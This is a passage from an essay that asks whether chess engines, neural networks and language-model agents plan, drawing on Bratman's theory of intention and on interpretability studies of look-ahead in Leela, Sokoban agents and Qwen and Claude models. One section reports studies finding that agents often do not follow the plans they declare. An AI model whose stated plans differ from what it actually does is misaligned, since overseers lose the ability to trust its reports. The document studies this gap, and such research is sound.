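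Some engines have come a little closer to writing an aim down. The Chessprogramming wiki describes "oracle" methods, in which, before searching, a program inspects the current position and fills in tables that give each piece a bonus for each square. The tables might favour an attack on the king, or an advance by two pawns against three. Such an aim is explicit in that the program chose it for this position and stored it. But a deep search ends in positions very different from the current one, and the tables may no longer suit them. The same position can also score differently depending on where the search began, so results stored during one search may be wrong for a later one. The wiki suggests using the tables only to decide which lines to search further.

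### Programs that write their plans down

David Wilkins took the idea much further with PARADISE, which he built at Stanford in the 1970s. The title of his 1979 thesis, *Using Patterns and Plans to Solve Problems and Control Search*, summarises the method. PARADISE looked for known patterns in a position, used them to form plans, and used the plans to decide which moves to examine. As a result, its searches were much smaller than those of ordinary chess programs.

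In *Symbolic*, Edwards (2004) explains the difference while describing his own planning program, which drew heavily on PARADISE. In his view, a conventional program searches blindly and relies on its tree of moves to discover everything. Symbolic was to search among plans instead, adding a position to the tree only when it needed one to check a plan. The hard programming tasks he listed included selecting a plan, carrying it out, finding where it fails, repairing it and scoring it. He had yet to do most of this work, so his post is better evidence of what an explicit plan involves than of how well such a program plays.

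Extra knowledge also affects the speed of the two kinds of program differently. A conventional engine may have to compute each added piece of chess knowledge at millions of positions, and Edwards notes that removing some can make the program better. He reports that adding patterns to PARADISE didn't slow its pattern matching much, and that the right additions made the whole search faster, presumably because better plans left fewer moves to examine. Pattern matching took up much of the program's time.

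Suppose a program of this kind stores the plan of doubling its rooks on the d-file. The plan is a representation, the program uses it to choose which moves to consider, and the program can discard it if it fails the test. This meets all of Cummins's conditions, at least in a modest way. If Black blocks the file with a knight, the program can record that the plan has failed and look for a way to remove the knight. An engine with the 0.3 bonus has no plan to mark as failed. It scores lines in which the file stays blocked 0.3 lower than it otherwise would, and it too may end up attacking the knight.

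An opponent might see no difference between a program with explicit plans and one without, and explicit plans don't guarantee stronger play. Edwards conceded that conventional programs worked and improved as they searched deeper. Part of the advantage he expected was for the programmer, because Symbolic was to narrate its own play. The narration would make gaps in the program's chess knowledge easy to find, so that someone could add the missing patterns.

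## Deciding afresh at every move

A program that writes down a plan to double its rooks can keep that plan for its next turn, whereas an ordinary engine has only the line it ranked best last time, which it need not follow. How much this difference matters depends on the benefits of sticking to a plan, which Michael Bratman tries to explain in his theory of intention.

### Why people settle things in advance

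Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide what to do as each situation arises. He gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, and people may have little of it when they need to act. They also need to coordinate their actions with other people and with what they themselves will do later.

His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is still mostly blank, so he has to decide how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has already arranged to meet an old friend then, which rules it out before he compares any prices. He then weighs the speed and convenience of a taxi and a bus against their cost.

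A plan also has to persist. If he reopened the question of flying on Sunday whenever he thought about the airport, the intention would save him no time, and his spouse could not arrange to meet the plane. Bratman thinks there can be a reason to stand by an intention even when the facts look different. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what currently seems best, which suggests there is no such reason. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than expected. Careful reconsideration might now favour the concert slightly, but it would take time and could upset other arrangements. If the gain is too small to justify that, it is reasonable to go to the theatre, even though a person choosing from scratch might reasonably pick the concert.

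An intention is a commitment in Bratman's sense because an earlier decision can change what it is reasonable to do now. He still thinks a person should reconsider when a change of plan is obviously worth the trouble. Mostly, though, people rely on habits that work well enough over the long run, since calculating whether to reconsider would use up the time they were trying to save.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) criticises this account from the perspective of reinforcement learning. In Bratman's account, people settle on an end and then think about means. But a system that simulates sequences of actions works out the value of an end together with the means of reaching it, so it selects both at once. Chess engines fit this description well, since they never choose to win a knight first and then search for a way to do it. However, the criticism is about how a decision forms, and a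 decision reached by simulation could still persist afterwards.

### A filter with an override

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines a design for artificial agents based on the theory. One component proposes ways to fill in the agent's unfinished plans. Another proposes new options when the surroundings change. A filter then checks whether each option is compatible with existing plans. A deliberation process weighs the compatible options against each other and adds the chosen one to the plans.

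The filter normally rejects an incompatible option. If the option meets certain override conditions, the agent instead compares it with what it had intended to do, though it may still keep its original intention. The filter must use much less computation than deliberation does, or it saves nothing.

Bratman and his co-authors give the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a dead display by replacing the picture tube, but arrives to find that somebody has turned the contrast down. Turning it up is far cheaper than replacing the tube, so reconsidering is worthwhile. In another version, the old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it, but Rosie spends more time weighing the two options than the improvement is worth. They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it carries on with its plan.

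| The new option is | Cautious: reconsider | Bold: carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Better, by more than the cost of deliberating | Pays | Does not pay |
| Better, by less than that cost | Does not pay | Pays |
| No better | Does not pay | Pays |

No override can always be right about when to deliberate, since that would require knowing the result of deliberation without deliberating. A bolder Rosie wastes less thought than a cautious one but misses more opportunities. Bratman later suggested that a designer, unlike a reflective person, is free to build in whichever rule works best in the long run, even if it occasionally holds the machine to a course that is obviously worse.

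Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* reviews experiments with such rules. Pollack and Ringuette used a simulated grid called Tileworld, where an agent pushes tiles into holes worth different numbers of points while new holes keep appearing. Their agent reconsidered its target only if another hole was worth more than the current one by a set margin. In a variant of the task, Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at every time step with agents that always finished what they had started. The persistent agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the constant reconsiderers did better when it changed very fast.

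Pollack and Ringuette allowed the margin to be minus infinity, in which case the agent deliberates about every option. A chess engine that searches from scratch on each turn is an agent with that setting.

### The argument from fresh search

The case against engines can now be put in three lines.

1. A plan binds later choices. Whoever has one keeps to it by default, sometimes even where a fresh decision would go the other way.
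2. An engine searches again on every move and is free to drop the line it found before.
3. Therefore an engine has no plan.

The first premise is true of plans in Bratman's sense. Someone who uses "plan" to mean a sequence of actions, or "planning" to mean comparing simulated futures, can reject the premise and still call engines planners.

The second premise conflates searching again with disregarding earlier decisions, but a system can search again and still take those decisions into account. Suppose a self-driving car's controller computes the steering for the next few seconds, carries out the first tenth of a second, and then computes the whole sequence again. Engineers call this model predictive control. A van is blocking the middle of the road, and passing it on the left scores almost the same as passing it on the right. If each calculation ignored the previous one, small measurement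 errors could keep switching the answer between left and right, and the car would head for the van. A designer can prevent this by adding a penalty for departing from the previous solution. With a penalty of 5 units, a car that has chosen left switches only when going right is better by more than 5. This margin is like the one in Tileworld, even though the car replans ten times a second.

In many engines, the last search affects the next one. These engines store the positions they have searched in a table, with a score, a depth and a best move for each, and much of the table still applies one turn later. The engine tries the stored best move first, which speeds up alpha-beta pruning and lets it search deeper. Alpha-beta also replaces its current choice only when another move scores strictly higher, so the stored move persists through ties, but an advantage of a hundredth of a pawn is enough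 to replace it.

Programs built like AlphaZero can carry over more by keeping the part of the search tree below the moves played. Say the old tree has 400 visits for move X and 100 for move Y. The new search finds a flaw in X and adds only 50 visits to it, against 250 for Y. The totals are 450 and 350, so the program plays X, although it might well have played Y if it had started with an empty tree. The old visits count as evidence about the position, even though their effect resembles an earlier decision resisting a later one, and another hundred or so visits to Y would overturn them. They also don't exclude any option or raise any question of means.

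Many engines keep computing while the opponent's clock is running, which programmers call pondering. The engine assumes that the opponent will play the reply in its principal variation and searches the resulting position. If the opponent plays that reply, the engine has a head start; if not, it searches the actual position instead. The assumption is a prediction about the opponent rather than an intention, because the engine has already made its own move. Pondering therefore differs from what Bratman and his co-authors observe in people, who base further reasoning on the assumption that they will do what they themselves plan.

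The conclusion therefore still holds for ordinary engines, with a small reservation for programs that carry over visit counts from one move's search to the next. It holds because of how people build engines, and someone could build a different one by adding a penalty for changing course.

### Would an unlimited player need a plan?

Defenders of engines can accept all this and deny that it is a failing. Thorsten Czub called for engines that plan in the 2020 forum thread *When will the chess programmers write an engine that plans ?*. In the same thread, a member posting as Rebel said that humans need plans only because they can't look 100 moves ahead without error. Another member, Rasmus Althoff, called human planning a fairly weak workaround for a lack of calculation. Bratman's first reason for having plans gives this view some support. As Cariani puts it, if there were no computational disadvantage,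 an agent could deliberate from scratch among all its options all the time.

Real engines are limited too, since none can search chess to the end and all play against a clock. *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a reply to Bratman, argues that some stability is a by-product of scheduling in any system whose reasoning uses time or other resources. Engines show a little of this stability within a single turn. Many cut a search short once the best move has stayed the same for several depths, although a longer search might have changed it, because the time may be more useful on later moves. Bratman would recognise the trade-off, but the stability ends as soon as the engine moves.

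A limited player doesn't necessarily have to commit itself across turns. Chess suits fresh deliberation unusually well. The position doesn't change while the engine computes, and the table of stored results saves much of the work of starting again. The opponent's reply can also change the situation completely at each turn, much as in the fast-changing version of Tileworld. Searching again at every move is therefore probably a good policy for an engine, even though its resources are finite.

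Bratman's other reason, coordination, is harder for the defenders to dismiss. A friend waiting in a restaurant needs to know that you'll turn up, however quickly you can think. An engine doesn't have to coordinate with other people, but its moves on different turns have to work together, and in some winning endgames they fail to do so.

### Won positions that never get won

King, bishop and knight can always mate a lone king, except in a few positions where a piece is lost at once, but it is one of the hardest basic mates. The attacker can force mate only in a corner of the colour the bishop controls. The defender therefore runs to a corner of the other colour, and the attacker has to drive the king out and along the edge of the board, with all three pieces taking turns to guard the escape squares. With best play this can take 33 moves, or 65 plies. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves by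 each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the attacker can't waste many moves.

A program that ranks moves only by the probability of winning has the same problem here as the greedy player that shuffled its queen without ever giving mate, because every move that keeps both pieces safe scores about 100%. More computing power doesn't help, since an unlimited reasoner would only confirm that all these moves win. A player with a plan would pick one of the winning routes and stay on it. The claim that only limited players need plans is therefore too hasty.

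Ruoss and colleagues ran into this problem with their ChessBench networks. Their training data gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%, however long it was, and the top bin of 128 covers all chances above about 99.2%. In an overwhelming position, several moves can fall into that bin. The network receives no record of its past moves, so it sometimes plays more or less at random "rather than committing to a plan that finishes the game".

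In one game, their smallest network had a mate in three against a human rated 2,145 but chose a different knight check that led to mate in five. The longer mate also wins if the network follows it up, but nothing guarantees that it will. It may switch to another win on the next turn and a third on the turn after that. Small chances of a mistake add up as the game goes on, and the network can end up drawing or even losing.

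The researchers worked around this by using Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. If the network rates all of its top five moves above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. The network's games against people and other programs can therefore include some closing moves chosen by search. They fixed a related fault more simply. The network has no information about whether a position has occurred before, so the program lowers the rating of any move that would complete a threefold repetition, and hence a draw, to 50%.

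Ruoss and colleagues say they used Stockfish to keep strategy consistent from one move to the next. Yet Stockfish doesn't commit to any strategy and decides afresh at each move. It makes progress because it scores a mate in three above a mate in five, and this better ranking of wins cured the indecision. After each correct move the mate is closer, and the next search selects a move that brings it closer still.

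The same method works for bishop and knight. Four pieces can stand on the board in at most about 30 million ways, counting whose turn it is, so a computer can work backwards from the mates and store the exact distance to mate for each position. A greedy player that always moves to the position with the lowest number will then win in time. Programmers can also give a bonus for pushing the bare king towards the correct corner, so that the engine's score rises as it makes progress, even when mate is too far ahead for its search to find. Even a network trained on the results of its own games can learn to score positions higher as they get closer to mate, because while the program still finds mate partly by chance, it wins more often from near positions than from distant ones. That difference shrinks as the program gets better at finishing.

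White (2002) made a similar complaint about blocked positions in *Is "Planning" Really Necessary?*. He thought engines played badly when the centre was closed because they had no specific plan to stick to. Bob Durrett pointed out that an engine would first have to stumble upon a good plan. White then proposed storing changes to the evaluation with each opening. In a blocked centre, for instance, the engine would discourage pawn exchanges until its pieces were developed and its king was safe. Such an engine would still search from scratch on every move, but under settings fixed early in the game. These settings are much closer to Bratman's idea than a leftover principal variation is, because they persist and steer the engine away from moves that conflict with them.

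### Plans that language-model agents write down

Some programs do keep a plan from one action to the next. In a language-model agent, a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or clicking a link, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. Many such agents begin by writing a plan, which stays in the text that the model reads before each action. The plan may or may not affect which actions the model chooses.

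In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task in the usual step-by-step loop. A rule-based checker tested whether the plan steps it could score appeared in the agent's actions in the declared order, allowing other actions in between. On simulated household tasks, one set of web tasks and a set of software repairs, between 12% and 45% of runs passed, depending on the model and the task. On a second set of web tasks, 42% to 68% passed. In the household tasks, 37% to 50% of runs passed when the plan had four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% when it had six or seven.

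These percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the checker agreed with two human judges at 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges agreed with each other at only 0.35. Leaving out a step can also be sensible. If an agent told to search the cupboards for a mug sees the mug on the table, Bratman would want the agent to change its plan.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that forced the model to follow its plan. One version carried out the original plan unchanged, and another revised the remaining steps after each step. Revising worked better on the household tasks for all three models. On software repair, the fixed plan worked better for two of the three, solving 30% of the tasks compared with 24% for one model, and 25% compared with 17% for the other. As in Tileworld, how often it was best to reconsider the plan depended on the task.

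A plan can match an agent's behaviour without causing it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a software-repair agent. The standard instructions contained a plan to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the bug, and validate the patch. When the plan was removed, the models still followed parts of it, presumably because they had learned the routine in training. When the instructions put the patch before the reproduction test, one model, Devstral-small, still wrote the test first, which suggests that it had followed the standard order at least partly out of habit.

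The written plan did have some influence, though. All four models solved fewer problems without it, and repeating it every five steps raised the success rate. A plan near the top of a long record seems to have less influence as error messages and file contents accumulate below it.

Following the plan could also do harm. In some cases that an agent solved only without a plan, the standard plan had led it to write a faulty reproduction test, and it then kept patching the code and failing the test. Rosie would be too bold if she behaved like that.

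Other studies find drawbacks both to replanning often and to committing early. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that planned one step at a time with agents that made a full plan and revised it only when needed. On well-defined question-answering tasks the two were about equally accurate, but full planning used far less text, which is the saving Bratman's theory predicts. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) lists instability as a drawback of replanning, since an agent that replans too often can backtrack and swing between subgoals. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which an agent picks whatever step looks best at the time and so commits itself early to something it can't undo. It lists limited commitment as a requirement for long tasks, along with evaluating future states and passing their values back.

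Most of the models that Oota and Liu tested are small or older, and stronger ones may keep to their plans better. But keeping to a plan may not always be better. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents explored a website and then revised their plans. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that perfectly matched a human plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed substantially more of their subgoals.

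## Look-ahead inside networks that run no search

A network that picks a chess move in a single pass writes no plan that researchers could compare with its later moves, as they can with a language-model agent. Suppose it sacrifices a knight, which works only because of a mate on its next turn. The network may have worked out the mate, or it may have learned a rule of thumb from millions of games that sacrifices in similar positions tend to succeed. Its rating doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers have looked for latent planning, meaning planning that takes place in a network's internal activity and never appears in writing.

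### Three conditions and two tools

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) proposed three conditions for decision-time planning. The agent has to form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. These conditions leave open whether a network trained only on rewards can plan. A definition that required an explicit model of the environment would rule this out, whatever goes on inside the network.

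A rule of thumb such as "give check if the king has no pawns in front of it" fails the first condition because it maps the present position directly to a move. A network could store thousands of such rules without representing any later move.

Researchers look for representations of later moves in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They train a probe, a small separate program, to predict something from these numbers, such as where a piece will move two plies later. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a linear probe predicts well, the information must be present in the activations in a fairly accessible form.

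Probes can mislead in two ways. A probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers train the same probe on an untrained network, or on the raw input, and check that it does much worse. The network might also not use the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although continuing the series takes no planning.

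Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs and save its activations from the second. They then rerun the first input, replacing a few activations with the saved ones. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information the network used. Researchers also set activations to zero (ablation) or add a chosen pattern to them (steering).

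### A rook move two plies away

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied these methods to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, with its tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores on each one.

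They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They dropped the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also dropped the ones Leela got wrong, because they wouldn't have known which later moves to look for. About 22,500 remained. The results therefore concern positions where look-ahead was especially likely and don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games.

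In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the mate, its activations on h4 should affect that choice. To test this, the researchers made a second board for each puzzle with a small change, such as a missing piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They patched activations from the second board into the first, one square and one layer at a time.

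Unsurprisingly, the changed square mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in late layers, because the network computes a move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, the destination of the third ply (h4 in the example) also became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of a move's probability divided by the probability of all other moves combined, so a drop of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which takes a move from 50% to 37%.

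The researchers also traced how the information travels. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares that governs how much passes between them. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the destination of the third ply to the destination of the first. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

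Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. For the piece that moves on the third ply, Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information out of the square it moves to. In the example, this should prevent the network from using the fact that a rook on h4 gives mate. The log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third ply.

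A probe identified the destination square of the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These experiments are good evidence that Leela sometimes chooses a move partly because of a specific later one. They satisfy the first and third of Bush's conditions reasonably well. The second is doubtful, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that his team would ideally have found a search tree but had to settle for something broader. Their results fit a network that starts from an attractive mate and works back to the move that prepares it, but they also fit one that takes each possible move and looks for good follow-ups. He also said that some puzzles showed no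 effect at all, which he considered good reason for scepticism.

### Longer lines and learned patterns

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead, to the fifth and seventh plies. Patching the destination square of the fifth ply had some effect in most types of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh ply with low accuracy, though somewhat better than probes on an untrained network. The attention head that carried information back from the third ply also mattered for later plies. This suggests that the network uses some of the same components to look different distances ahead.

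Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and the head's importance varied greatly between types. It was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the next move went elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head stood out. A general search routine would be unlikely to depend so much on where the captures happen.

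Sceptics have offered the simpler explanation that Leela has learned patterns that span several moves. In the example, the pattern might be that the knight can reach g6, a pawn has to take it, and the rook can then reach h4 safely. A network that matches this pattern has to use information about h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it too. Unfamiliar positions should distinguish the two explanations, because a general look-ahead procedure would still work there but stored patterns would no longer apply.

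One test used composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games. A player who has calculated a forced mate is confident of winning, but on problems with only one winning move, the Leela network's estimate of its chance of winning averaged about 40% for the mates it solved and about 30% for those it missed. The network also found longer mates no harder than shorter ones, although people and engines that search do find them harder. A defender of look-ahead can reply that these problems were so difficult that the network often found the first move without detecting the mate that followed. Jenner and colleagues had excluded puzzles that a weaker network solved, partly to avoid such lucky successes. The test also does not rule out a mixture, in which the network relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead helps occasionally. On more ordinary mates, the newer Chessformer network did get worse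 as the mates got longer.

Some of this dispute is about degree. A pattern that checks where the rook can go after the pawn captures already represents a future move, and the heads that follow rook or knight moves work in many positions. But the differences Cruz found between puzzle types suggest that the network uses a collection of partly specialised methods. It seems to lie somewhere between a lookup table and a search program.

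A network that weighs alternatives would be closer to planning in the sense of simulating and comparing. Cruz tested 609 puzzles with two promising lines and reports that disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. Jenner told Filan about a similar experiment that Jenner's team never published. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack, the network's estimate of its chances stayed high when the team interfered with one way but fell sharply when they interfered with both. A system that takes the better of two options would behave like this, but a few positions can't show how common the behaviour is.

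### Solutions that disappear before the last layer

A network may find the right move and still play another one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, took the network that Jenner's team had studied and checked which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but was later overtaken. They used the same selection rules as Jenner's team, but kept puzzles that the network had solved at some layer and then got wrong, and collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Nearly half of them ended in checkmate.

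The earlier experiments gave similar results on forgotten puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead. The destination of the third ply was again unusually important, and probes could predict the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one mate in two, cutting the single attention weight lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead had supported the move, but not enough for the network to choose it.

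The failure is odder because, in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. In those puzzles, a greedy one-ply program comparing the two positions by value would have chosen correctly.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused the forgetting. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. They measured each layer's preferences with terms from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation, such as king safety, and found that late layers increasingly favoured safe play. They then steered the activations just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

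However, the steering probably did more than uncover solutions the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved about a third of those that the unsteered network had failed at every layer. Puzzles reward attacking moves, so any push towards attack is likely to help. The preference for safety is also useful. Taking the network's move one layer early lowers its rating from 2,268 to 1,670, so whatever the last layer does greatly improves its play overall.

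When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's tree search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The policy network learned to imitate the results of that search, not to solve puzzles, but training on such positions would still have pushed it towards the solution. The training target is therefore unlikely to explain why the network fails these puzzles.

Bush's third condition, that plans influence behaviour, is a matter of degree. A network can represent a winning line, and that line can have some influence on its choice of move, yet a learned preference can still lead it to play something else. If planning means choosing by the consequences, the network in these cases computes some of the consequences, but another factor determines its move.

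In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a newer Leela network. They broke its activations into features, which are patterns that each respond to something fairly specific, such as one's own pawn or a square that an enemy rook covers. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture.

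Black had a rook on f7, but a black knight on g7 blocked its path to h7. The feature for squares covered by a rook was active on g7 and not on h7. When the researchers copied it onto h7, as if the rook could recapture there, the queen move's probability fell to 9.3%. The network's output thus depended on whether Black could answer the capture, but it also depended on things that had nothing to do with the mate. Removing a white pawn on g2 raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%, although a one-ply search would find the mate with or without the pawn.

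Lin and colleagues also listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. Across a sample of real positions, only about 7% of the features on either list appeared on both. The network therefore seems to assess different moves largely separately and at the same time, which is part of what comparing options requires. However, some separation is expected because the network computes each move's score from its start and end squares. The overlap also doesn't measure how many plies ahead each assessment looks.

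### Routes for boxes in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of latent planning so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game with no opponent in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Bush and colleagues trained a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns from rewards alone, with no model of the game. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each action, and carries activations over from one action to the next. Earlier work had shown that such agents solve more puzzles if they get extra time before moving. That improvement suggests planning, though complicated rules of thumb might also produce it.

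The grid in this version has 64 squares and four boxes. The researchers guessed that a planning agent would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either value may be "never". They trained linear probes to predict these facts, each using only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself.

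The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths that led boxes to targets. Some paths had gaps, such as one missing arrow in an otherwise complete route. Still, the paths were close to a plan in the classical sense, and the researchers could read them before the agent carried them out.

The arrows also changed as the agent computed. In some examples, a longer route replaced a shorter one that was blocked. In others, the agent reassigned a box to a different target. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, much as in a search that works from both ends. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. Bush and colleagues treat the changing routes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans.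 This is the weakest part of their case, because it rests mainly on examples and not on an intervention in the evaluation itself.

Their evidence that the plans guide behaviour is much stronger. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. The routes were for the agent in some puzzles and for a box in others. They then added the probes' pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to a square on the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the percentage of 200 puzzles of each kind that the agent solved by the long route.

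| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, control | Box's route | Box's route, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control figures for the agent's route varied widely between random patterns, but the difference is still large and would be hard to explain if the agent never used the activations. Jenner told Filan that his team had no comparable result in chess, where they could make the network miss its best move but couldn't make it choose a particular alternative.

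The researchers also saved copies of the network at intervals during training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could predict its future moves well, as we would expect if it used the extra time to improve its plans.

Planning as simulation fits this agent well, if one accepts the evidence about evaluation. It is harder to judge whether the agent commits to a plan. Unlike a chess network that starts afresh each turn, the agent carries its activations from turn to turn, so a route worked out on one turn can still be there on the next. But Bush and colleagues added the "never" pattern at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have kept to an altered route if they had stopped adding it.

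### Why one word at a time settles nothing

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This doesn't prove that it can't plan, though people often think so. A chess engine also outputs one move at a time, and it can look ahead before choosing each move. Outputting a single item doesn't show how much computation went into choosing it. A transformer can also reuse activations from earlier tokens when it chooses later ones, so what it computes at the start of a line may still affect the end.

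Training such models to predict the next token doesn't rule out planning either, because the right next token can depend on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on whether the next word will be "bookkeeper" or "accountant".

Rhyming couplets test look-ahead over a longer span. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended "had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, it ended with "a powerful habit".

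This case is a good example of look-ahead because the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. A model that improvised would write most of the line first and choose a rhyme only at the end, and the result might be awkward. Here the final word was a goal that the rest of the line led up to. The choice of word slightly resembles an intention in Bratman's sense, since it was made early and persisted, and later words fitted it. But the experiment didn't test whether the model would keep its chosen word when a better one came up.

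### Words that prepare for a later word

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions. First, the model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word or idea, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to produce earlier words that allow the later word or idea to follow, which they call backward planning.

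The second condition excludes many cases where a later word is merely predictable. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is Austin", but it would have written "is" even without that representation.

They tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. One task required choosing between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the others fell in between. Another task required choosing between "is" and "are". After reading that there were five dogs and that four of them left, the model had to continue "Now there", where the right verb depends on the number that follows it. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction and still write things like "there are 1 dog".

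In the financial-records example, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that were active before it chose the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences that needed it. Multiplying them by five often corrected the mistake when a model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is so common that the models choose it by default. The middle-sized models also had planning features but often failed, so the ability seems to develop gradually.

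The "accountant" features evidently work largely through other features, such as ones that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the accountant features while holding all other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared. This is evidence against the objection that "accountant" and "an" are simply associated, so that a feature for one directly promotes the other.

This is planning over a very short distance. As in a classical plan, the model uses a representation of the goal to select a suitable step towards it. The experiments don't show a model comparing several continuations and choosing the best, as planning by simulation would require.

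The results for couplets were more negative. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme, the larger models used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which showed that they had planned forward. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the line the model had written originally and the one it wrote after the change, removed the last word from each, and asked the model to finish both with the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often, so the altered wording didn't set up the new rhyme any better than the original wording did.

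The model seems to write most of the second line without much planning for its ending. Near the end of the line, it retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line and finds a word that fits. In a few cases it prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that it planned whole lines. They suggest that training may partly explain this. During training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own wrong word.

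### Planning and improvising in the same model

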